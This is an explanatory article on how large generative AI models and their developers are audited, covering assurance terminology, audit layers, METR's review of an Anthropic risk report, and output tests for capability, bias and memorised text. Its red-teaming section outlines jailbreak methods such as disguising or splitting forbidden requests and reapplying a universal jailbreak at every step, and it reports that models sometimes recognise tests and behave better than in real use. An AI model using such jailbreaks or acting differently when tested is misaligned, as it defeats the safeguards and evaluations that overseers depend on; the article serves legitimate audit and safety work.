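# Auditing large generative AI models: methods and institutions

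## What is an audit of a generative AI model?

An audit of a generative AI model is a systematic examination of the model, and usually of the company behind it, by a qualified party. The auditor gathers evidence, compares it with a stated standard or with the company's own claims, and reaches a conclusion that other people can rely on. Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio or computer code on request. The best known are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers publish claims about their models, for instance that a model refuses to help with weapons or would be hard for outsiders to steal. Customers, regulators and the public depend on these claims but can rarely check them.

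Auditing is an established practice in financial accounting and worker safety, but it is newer in AI. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) traces the field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. Most of the procedures that followed dealt with one sector, such as hiring software, or with one stage of development.

### How developers make and release a model

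*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI model into stages, which often overlap. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data while a learning algorithm corrects its mistakes by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which holds a lot of general information but needs more work before it suits a particular use.

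In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward can be based on people's preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications.

Developers then build the model into a system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Both the model and the system around it can have safeguards. Post-training can make the model refuse certain requests, and filters around it can block harmful inputs or outputs. Auditors therefore learn nothing about the filters if they test only the model, and may be unable to tell which safeguard stopped a request if they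 test only the system.

Most users reach the system through a website or an app. Other companies connect their own software to it through an application programming interface (API), so a retailer, for example, can run a customer-service chatbot on a model it did not build. Some developers instead publish the model's weights for anyone to download. After release, developers of hosted systems keep collecting feedback, training the model further and changing the software around it.

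### Evaluation, verification, audit and certification

Suppose a developer releases a chatbot and states that it refuses 99 percent of requests for help with making a biological weapon. People could examine the chatbot in several ways, and the terms for these methods are easy to confuse. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that distinguish them.

Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A tester who sends the chatbot 1,000 such requests and counts the refusals has carried out an evaluation, whether or not the developer has claimed anything. Verification establishes whether a claim is true. To verify the figure of 99 percent, a checker would obtain the developer's test records, repeat the test on the same version of the chatbot and report whether the figure holds.

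Assessment is the general word for both activities, whether or not they are rigorous. A journalist who reads the developer's documentation and tries a few dozen prompts has assessed the chatbot.

In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance, meaning justified confidence for people who cannot check for themselves. An auditor of the chatbot would verify the 99 percent figure, but would also check whether the test requests resembled those of a real attacker, whether the filters were running in the released version, and whether staff followed the company's own rules when they approved the release. The auditor would then give a reasoned conclusion. Because the effort behind such a conclusion can vary a good deal, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance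 Levels to grade the confidence that an audit supports.

Certification is a formal statement that something meets specified requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, uses the term only for statements by third parties and calls a company's statement about its own product a "declaration". The chatbot's developer might obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI risks. OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic hold such certificates. As the policy institute CEPA points out, the certificate confirms that a company has a process for identifying and managing risks, but does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. Certification would not test the 99 percent figure. Brown (2026), of the audit firm BABL AI, similarly argues in *We Already Have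 a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company can keep excellent governance documents and still deploy a hiring model with biased results.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses these words differently. It reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for examinations of technology and process together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. To interpret either word in a company's announcement, a reader needs to know what the assessor examined and against which requirements.

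### Internal, customer and third-party review

The same test carries different weight depending on who runs it. ISO/IEC call a review "first-party" when the organisation that provides the product conducts it, or when an outside consultant does so under that organisation's control. A developer that hires contractors and directs their attacks on its chatbot has therefore conducted a first-party review. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists finding risks and preparing for certification among the uses of such reviews.

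A second-party review is done by someone with an interest in using the product, such as a bank that tests the chatbot before signing a contract. ISO/IEC also count regulators as second parties when they act on behalf of consumers, reasoning that these regulators represent users' interests.

Third-party reviewers are independent of the provider and have no such interest. Writers on AI tend to use the term more loosely, for any assessor that is neither the developer nor its customer. Brundage and colleagues, for example, apply it to pre-release model tests run by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

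### The five roles in an assurance engagement

Accountants have a more exact scheme for who does what. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) general standard for engagements that concern something other than past financial information. It applies to subjects as different as greenhouse-gas statements and internal controls, and Brown argues that it also suits AI systems. In an assurance engagement, an independent professional gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in the result of measuring something against criteria. This definition implies five roles.

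| Role | Function under ISAE 3000 | In an audit of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The developer |
| Measurer or evaluator | Applies the criteria and produces a result | The developer's test team, or a specialist testing firm |
| Engaging party | Agrees the terms of the work with the practitioner | The developer, a regulator or a large customer |
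| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and expresses the conclusion | The independent auditor |
| Intended users | Make decisions on the basis of the result | Business customers, regulators, insurers |

One organisation may hold several of these roles, but the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, the engaging party or an intended user. The developer can be responsible for the chatbot, run the tests and hire the auditor in the same engagement. It can also be an intended user, but ordinarily not the only one. If nobody else will use the result, the practitioner may still apply the standard's principles but must restrict the report to the developer. A confidential review that only the developer reads may improve the chatbot, but the public cannot rely on it.

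What the auditor does also depends on who does the measuring. In an "attestation engagement", someone else measures and the auditor checks the result. For example, if the developer reports 99 percent, the auditor looks for material errors in that report. In a "direct engagement", the auditor runs the tests and presents the findings. Either kind can aim for one of two levels of confidence, which accountants call reasonable and limited assurance.

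An audit needs criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the subject. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "The chatbot is safe" is too vague. "The released version refuses at least 99 percent of the requests in a specified test set" comes closer, because two auditors could apply it and expect similar results. It could still be incomplete, since a test set with only English requests would omit information that a buyer in Brazil or Japan needs. Accountants can often use criteria issued by a recognised body. According to Brown, most criteria in AI audits are still written for a single engagement, so the auditor has to judge whether they are suitable as well as whether the developer meets them.

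### Access and documents

An auditor's evidence depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and read its outputs, much as a customer does. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights and the computations that lead to an answer, and in some arrangements modify the model. Brundage and colleagues call the range between these "gray-box" access. It might include the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, or its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer). All three terms describe access to the model alone, and an auditor needs internal records and interviews with staff to find out who approved a release and on what evidence.

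An auditor can check two kinds of document that developers publish. A system card accompanies a new model or product and describes its properties, tests, risks and safeguards; some developers call theirs a "model card". A safety framework is a company-wide policy that sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given threshold. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The chatbot's refusal rate would appear in its system card, while the framework would show what the developer had promised to do if the rate was too low. However, companies write both documents themselves, and a company that promises little can comply easily, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards and good industry practice as well.

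### Why generative models are hard to audit

Compared with a generative model, a program that ranks job applicants has a narrow task, so an auditor can say fairly precisely what would count as a failure. The program scores applications, and the auditor can check whether it selects men and women at rates that differ by more than a limit set in advance.

A generative model has no fixed task. Mökander and colleagues describe its possible inputs and outputs as nearly limitless, which makes it infeasible to guard against every risk beforehand. Harm also depends on the setting, since the same explanation of how a lock fails can help a locksmith or a burglar. People also disagree about some of the properties an auditor might want to measure, such as truthfulness or hate speech, so it can be hard to agree even on a baseline.

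A generative model may also refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on the next, and Brown notes that auditors have no settled rule for how many responses make a sufficient sample. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries, an auditor who sends the request 1,000 times has only about a one-in-ten chance of seeing the failure. A larger sample improves the odds for that request but doesn't show how the chatbot responds to differently worded ones. Unlike job-ranking programs, generative models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

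An audit can also go out of date, because a developer may retrain the model, replace a filter or connect the chatbot to new tools the week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. An audit report on a chatbot needs to identify the version and safeguards that the auditor examined, or later readers cannot know whether its findings still apply.

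Finally, many products can depend on one model. A flaw in it may affect a tutoring app, a legal search tool and a bank's help desk at once, although none of the companies that run them can inspect the weights or the training data. If harm follows, it is often unclear whether the developer or the company that adapted the model is responsible. Mökander and colleagues argue against auditing only the finished products, where the harm would occur, because some problems, such as those in the training data, are best managed by the developer. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An audit of the model alone is also limited, because the auditor cannot foresee how each bank or hospital will configure it.

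### The case for outside audit

Some of the facts the public would need to judge a model are confidential for good reason. A full description of the filter against biological-weapons requests, for example, would help people get round it. Much of the rest needs an expert to interpret. An outside auditor can study such material under a duty of confidentiality and publish only the conclusion. Companies already accept similar arrangements with financial auditors and with penetration testers, the specialists they hire to break into their networks. Outside audits also address a conflict of interest, because a developer that judges whether its model is safe enough to release gains from releasing it sooner. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Colleagues who have worked closely together may also stop questioning shared assumptions.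 Several of these authors have an interest in the question because they work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, which has reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, but the conflict they describe is clear from the developer's position alone. It justifies asking for an independent check, though not at any price, since audits cost money and take staff time. Brundage and colleagues also accept that audits achieve little without meaningful standards to audit against and strong reasons for companies to comply.

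## What do auditors examine in the company, the model and its applications?

A dangerous answer from an AI product may originate with the company that trained the model, in the model itself or in software that another company built around it. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues propose a separate audit for each. A governance audit examines the developer's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility. A model audit examines the model after pre-training but before anyone adapts it for a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model. In 2024, Mökander and colleagues extended the scheme from language models to systems that generate images, audio and code. The scheme is a proposal that combines older practices from IT auditing, software testing and product certification, not a description of what auditors already do.

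| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Internal documents, staff, facilities and training data | The model, with permission to alter it, and its training data | Usually the access that any customer has, plus published documents |
| Procedure | Review how the company manages risk, assemble a record of the model's development, and map who is responsible for what | Test performance, robustness to unusual inputs, truthfulness and how easily outsiders can extract training data | Check the product's purpose against the law and the developer's rules, then measure its effects before and after launch |
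| Output | A full report for the developer's directors, with selected findings for regulators and companies that use the model | A report on the model's capabilities and limitations | A public report or summary, and logs of the product's outputs |

No auditor can test every property of a general-purpose model. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing properties that relate to a known harm, carry over from the model to products built on it, and can be measured with existing tools. The properties in the table are their examples, though the 2024 version leaves out truthfulness.

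### A medical app under three audits

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model, and a small company uses it to build an app that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In the governance audit, the auditor reads the developer's release checklists, interviews the people who signed them and records which uses the developer allows. This developer allows general health information but forbids advice on individual doses unless a clinician checks it.

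The model auditor asks the model medical questions, rewords them as a worried patient might, and tries to extract personal details from the training data. TruthfulQA, a general test, has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including healthcare, but Mökander and colleagues warn that a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field. The auditor might find that the model handles adult medicines well but makes mistakes about children's doses.

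The application auditor can use both sets of findings. In what Mökander and colleagues call a functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the app is lawful, which may include whether it needs approval as a medical device. The auditor also checks whether the app keeps to the developer's rules and blocks questions about children's doses. In the impact audit, the auditor looks at what happens to the app's users rather than at its design, for instance whether patients who write poor English get worse advice. This work continues after launch.

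Now suppose that, to save money, the app sends the model only the last ten messages of each conversation. A patient mentions a penicillin allergy, asks a dozen other questions, and then asks whether some leftover amoxicillin would help a sore throat. Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin, but the model no longer receives the message about the allergy, so the app tells the patient how to take the drug. The model auditor would not find this fault, because the model gives the right warning when it has the full conversation. The governance auditor would not find it either, because the developer did not write the app. An application auditor could find it, but only by holding conversations long enough to trigger it.

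Mökander and colleagues also want developers to use logs from applications when they redesign a model or revise its documentation, and want governance auditors to check that a procedure for this exists. If nobody at the developer reads the app company's reports of wrong answers, a governance auditor will discover this by asking to see the replies, which tests of the model and the app would not cover.

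The scheme has gaps of its own. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for all developers but use application audits more selectively, so this app might not be audited. They also decided against governance audits of the companies that build applications, because there are too many of them, so nobody would check how the app company tests its software updates. For medical products, they suggest adding application audits to the existing testing and certification of medical devices, which would close part of the gap.

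### Checking whether a company follows its safety framework

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. A governance auditor can check whether such a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an outsider might do this. It distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether the company did what it promised, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the promised measures are enough to control the risk. At the time, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance on how to conduct one.

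The reviewer first needs the framework's commitments in a form that can be checked. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In a control framework, the company breaks this promise down into specific measures, called controls. It might name two employees to monitor the safety case, review possible threats every quarter and meet to discuss the safety case after each release. The reviewer then picks controls at random, marks each one "yes" or "no" and notes any deviations.

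A yes or no may be too crude for commitments that describe a continuing process, so Homewood and colleagues suggest rating these on a five-level maturity scale. For example, a company that promises to forecast when its models will become dangerous would be at level one if it did little or no forecasting. It would be at level three if it made forecasts consistently and used them in management decisions. Companies often choose level three as their target.

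Grading a company's commitments as written takes less work, but some are too vague to grade this way. In its 2025 framework, for example, Anthropic stated that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model. Anthropic would comply with this whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with conditions that trigger a consultation.

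The reviewer also has to decide what evidence to ask for. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is meant to make decisions. Approval emails and request tickets show whether a procedure exists and how a particular decision passed through it. To learn what happens in practice, the reviewer can interview staff, sit in on meetings or follow a task from start to finish. System logs and the reviewer's own tests give the most direct evidence about safeguards. For the quarterly threat review, a reviewer could read the policy, ask for the minutes of the last four meetings and then ask participants separately what they discussed. Each step makes the finding more reliable but takes more staff time and exposes more confidential material.

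Employees may not be candid in interviews because they fear retaliation, worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or have a financial interest in the model's release. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers. They also expect companies to follow their frameworks more closely when a review is coming, but the research they cite comes from other kinds of workplace.

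Such a review might find lapses like those Anthropic reported in October 2024, after checking its own first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026). For example, it had completed its latest evaluations three days after the required three-month interval ended. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance (elicitation), such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. An outsider could find the first lapse from dated records, but would need to know how to test models to find the second.

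Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed work. An evaluation five months after the previous one would have broken the old rule but would comply with the new one. A compliance review could confirm that the evaluation complied with the new rule, but only an adequacy review could establish whether six months is too long.

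### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires the company to publish Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models. One section of the February 2026 report covered the danger from automated research and development (R&D), in which AI takes over researchers' work and could speed up progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D by Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very low. METR assessed adequacy rather than compliance by examining whether the evidence supported that conclusion.

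Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests were not informative. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

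Anthropic gave METR an unpublished document containing an internal review of the report, some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress, the survey questions and details of how it had followed up with participants. In correspondence, it also shared examples of the model's mistakes. METR could also draw on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

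METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate to show it. The lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", defined as below 50 percent, so someone who put the chance at 45 percent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 1 percent. The survey was small, and employees read at the start that Anthropic would use it to help rule out a dangerous level of capability. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because such judgements had proved unreliable in its own experiments with software developers.

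Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR noted that employees might feel pressure in such conversations to give answers that implied less risk. It had no reason to think this had happened, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. One of the five never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had written that no participant thought the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) rated this error a significant issue. METR learned of the missing answer from its correspondence with Anthropic, so readers of the published report alone could not have found the error.

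METR objected to the reasoning as well as the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed AI would automate AI research first. METR thought this likely but wanted an explicit argument for it. METR also thought that ruling out full automation was not enough, because progress could speed up dramatically if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction. Anthropic's own policy supports this objection, since Anthropic also considers the threshold reached if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause.

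With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. Much of this evidence appeared after the model's release, so Anthropic could not have used it to decide whether to release the model.

The review of this one section took about seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it, and it requested no redactions. METR also wrote an updated version on the assumption that Anthropic will correct its description of the survey. In this version, METR raises no issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence but still finds the evidence inadequate.

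### The organisation as the unit of audit

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should judge the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can give a false impression of the developer. In the medical example, an auditor might test the model that the app uses and find its safeguards sound, while the developer supplies a hospital with a version with fewer restrictions. The developer might also connect a model that is safe on its own to tools that make it dangerous. It might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed on its training servers, where a thief could copy them and run the model without filters.

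They want audits to cover at least four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, fraud and the development of weapons.
- Unintended system behaviour includes accidents, such as the deletion of critical files, and systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.
- Information security covers the theft of weights or customer data, and tampering with models.
- Emergent social phenomena are harms that arise from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

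Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This suggests that the categories fit the harms reported so far, but the comparison cannot show whether they cover catastrophes that have not yet happened. Brundage and colleagues deliberately leave out broader changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

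To assess these risks, the auditor would examine digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. Digital systems include public products, unreleased models and versions for particular customers. Mökander and colleagues have no separate layer for hardware, but Brundage and colleagues include it because someone with access to the machines might steal a model, and because records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the company had not disclosed. The review of governance covers much the same ground as a governance audit, but the auditor would also use it to judge how far to trust the company's other evidence, for example by asking who wrote a document and what they stood to gain.

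This approach also covers models that a company uses only internally, which an audit tied to a product's release could miss. METR tried out this kind of assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examines the risks from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

However, their proposal does not cover companies that only build products on someone else's model. Even a thorough organisation-level audit of the developer would therefore miss the medical app's fault with the penicillin allergy. Brundage and colleagues accept that high-risk uses need their own assessments, so their proposal widens the governance and model layers without replacing application audits.

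Examining a whole company is also expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of their four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Such an audit focuses on one system and usually reveals little about the rest of the company. A second-level audit, which looks more broadly at company practices, might cost $1 million or more, and the continuous audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The developer's staff would also have to find documents, give interviews and supervise access to confidential material. Homewood and colleagues point out that some costs of a review are the same however narrow it is, so smaller AI companies may be unable to afford even a limited one.

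## What can testing a model's outputs show?

An auditor who cannot examine a whole company can still test what its model produces. Most output tests need only black-box access, so researchers and customers can run them too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test supports, because the right set-up depends on the claim. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the best set-up that a capable user could build. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest credible attacker. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, but the distinction is useful because a fair comparison of two models may understate what both can do.

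### Capability tests and elicitation

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a computer network. The evaluator works out how the ability could lead to harm, chooses tasks that represent steps toward that harm, and collects results from people or older models for comparison. The evaluator then tries to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

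*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, lists several ways to elicit a capability. Evaluators can reword prompts, adjust settings such as the randomness of the output, train the model further on similar tasks or get round its refusals. They can also build a scaffold (OpenAI calls it a "harness"), which is software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. AISI tunes the set-up on one group of tasks and scores the model on another, because tuning on the test tasks would inflate the score. Experts or a second model grade the answers.

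The set-up matters most when the model acts as an agent and works through many steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how scores change with the budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, for a total of 12 models. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many fields, increasing it from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. Larger budgets added only about 0.3 points on a software test and a medical one, but all ten models that attempted a set of hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of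 50 million tokens. The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets, so an auditor who uses the same budget each year may underestimate progress.

In half of the main runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The first figure is more relevant to uses like hacking, where the user can usually see whether an attack has worked, and the second to uses like medical advice, where a patient often cannot tell whether the answer is right.

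The scaffold can matter as much as the budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 points between the best and worst scaffold. This excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

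The main source of error in these tests is weak elicitation, which makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the scaffold and budget with every score. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, they should present it as a lower bound on the model's capability.

### Red teaming of safeguards

Red teamers look for jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. The auditor first decides which version of the model and its filters to attack, and what kind of attacker to imitate, including the attacker's skill, time and money. Specialists then try to get the model to answer a list of forbidden requests, for example by disguising a request or splitting it into parts that look harmless. They record how long each success took and whether the same method works on other requests. A method that works across many categories of request is called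 a universal jailbreak. The developer can then fix the weakness and ask the team to try again.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also compared two leading models released six months apart and found that an expert needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The comparison covers only two systems and one type of misuse, so it does not give a general rate of improvement. The time needed to find a jailbreak is still worth reporting, because a pass-or-fail result would have been the same for both models.

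Output tests go wrong mainly when the testers' attacks are weaker than real ones. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked across the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that reapplied the jailbreak at every step of a longer task. OpenAI warns that tests with simple prompts could miss how severe such an attack can become. It also warns that testers with far more resources than any plausible attacker can exaggerate the danger. If a red team finds nothing, the auditor has learned only that this team could not break the system in the time available.

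### Paired prompts and unequal treatment

An auditor can test for unequal treatment by giving a model two versions of a case that differ only in a trait that should make no difference, such as race, and comparing the answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) did this with job applications. Each pair of fictitious candidates had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a call. Fourteen models each judged 24,024 pairs, based on 6,006 real job advertisements.

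A pair shows a preference only when the model gives its two candidates different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percent of all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points, even after a correction for the number of models tested.

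These results may depend on how the researchers signalled race, which is the main source of error in this method. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, legal or salary advice. The prompts signalled the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label. The answers varied more with the type of signal than with the race it indicated. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some signals suggested that the model favoured Black users, while others suggested the reverse. An audit that uses only names therefore cannot establish how a model treats people who reveal their race in other ways.

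Random variation can also look like bias. In the larger of two studies in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 24 configurations of 17 models and made 1,386 comparisons between patients. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 69 of these would look significant by chance even if the models treated everyone alike. After correcting for this, they found no significant differences. They also measured how often a model changed its answer to an identical prompt, since a gap smaller than this variation is not evidence of bias.

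However, their result does not prove equal treatment, because the smaller study could have missed differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids. The same White male patient also received the high opioid dose in 6 percent of responses from one combination of model and settings and 93 percent from another, so a hospital needs to test the exact combination it uses. Other medical tasks have produced clear differences between patient groups. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions, and the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ as for other groups.

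### Audits of image generators

Image generators need a different procedure, because a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" leaves the person's gender open. The auditor generates many images from neutral prompts, labels the people in them and compares the proportions with a chosen reference. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 3,217 prompts about everyday activities, places, objects and jobs. Each prompt had five wordings, and each model generated 40 images per wording, for a total of about 3.2 million images. One program located the people and another labelled their apparent gender. The researchers discarded images with no clearly gendered person or with both men and women, which left 2,293,295. Women appeared in about 3 percent of the remaining images for mowing and 88 percent of those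 for baby care.

The labels are the main source of error. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) labelled its 8,100 images with a program trained mainly on real photographs. One author checked 50 of the images by hand and agreed with the program on 48. With a sample this small, the program's error rate could still be above 10 percent. Such errors could hardly explain the main result, that 76.4 percent of 8,000 images of workers showed men. They could affect smaller differences, such as the one between 77 percent for one version of the Stable Diffusion generator and 81 percent for a later version.

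The reference figure can also be uncertain. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown compared the images with a workforce that is 46 percent female, but this figure combines janitors, who are about 29 percent female, with housekeeping cleaners, who are about 89 percent female. The size of the measured bias depends on which of these jobs the auditor takes "cleaner" to mean.

### Tests for reproduced training data

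Authors and publishers want to know whether a model has memorised their work. An auditor can test this by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They took 100 tokens of a book, used the first 50 as the prompt, and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book.

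A passage counted as extracted if the model's probability of generating it was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in 1,000 tries. Matching 50 tokens in a row is hard. Even if each correct token had a probability of 90 percent, the whole passage would have a probability of only about 0.5 percent. The calculation uses the model's token probabilities, which black-box access does not provide.

An auditor who reports only a model's average rate of memorisation can miss books that it has memorised almost entirely. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of the passages in a large collection of books, but it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. With a stricter threshold of 1 percent, researchers could still extract 91 percent of *Harry Potter*, compared with 0.4 percent of the novel *Sandman Slim*.

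False matches are the main source of error, because a model can produce a common phrase without having memorised the book. Cooper and colleagues checked for this with books published after the models' training and found matches only in copyright notices and popular quotations. They probably undercounted the memorised text because their threshold was strict.

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a rival to the study that Cooper led. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, but it counted matches of only five words, whereas the usual minimum is about 37. Its prompts contained detailed plot summaries, which often included phrases from the book. The researchers removed overlaps of five words or more, but they ran no tests on books that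 the models could not have seen. Cooper accepts that they also found genuine copies hundreds of words long. The study is therefore good evidence that the models had memorised some passages, but not most of a book.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose an auditor runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. At any higher rate, the auditor would have had more than a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. When *p* is small, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

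After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. For a chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot rule out 100,000. To lower the bound to 100 failures a day, the auditor would need 3 million trials without a failure, and to lower it to one a day, 300 million. The same arithmetic limits what test flights can prove about an aircraft.

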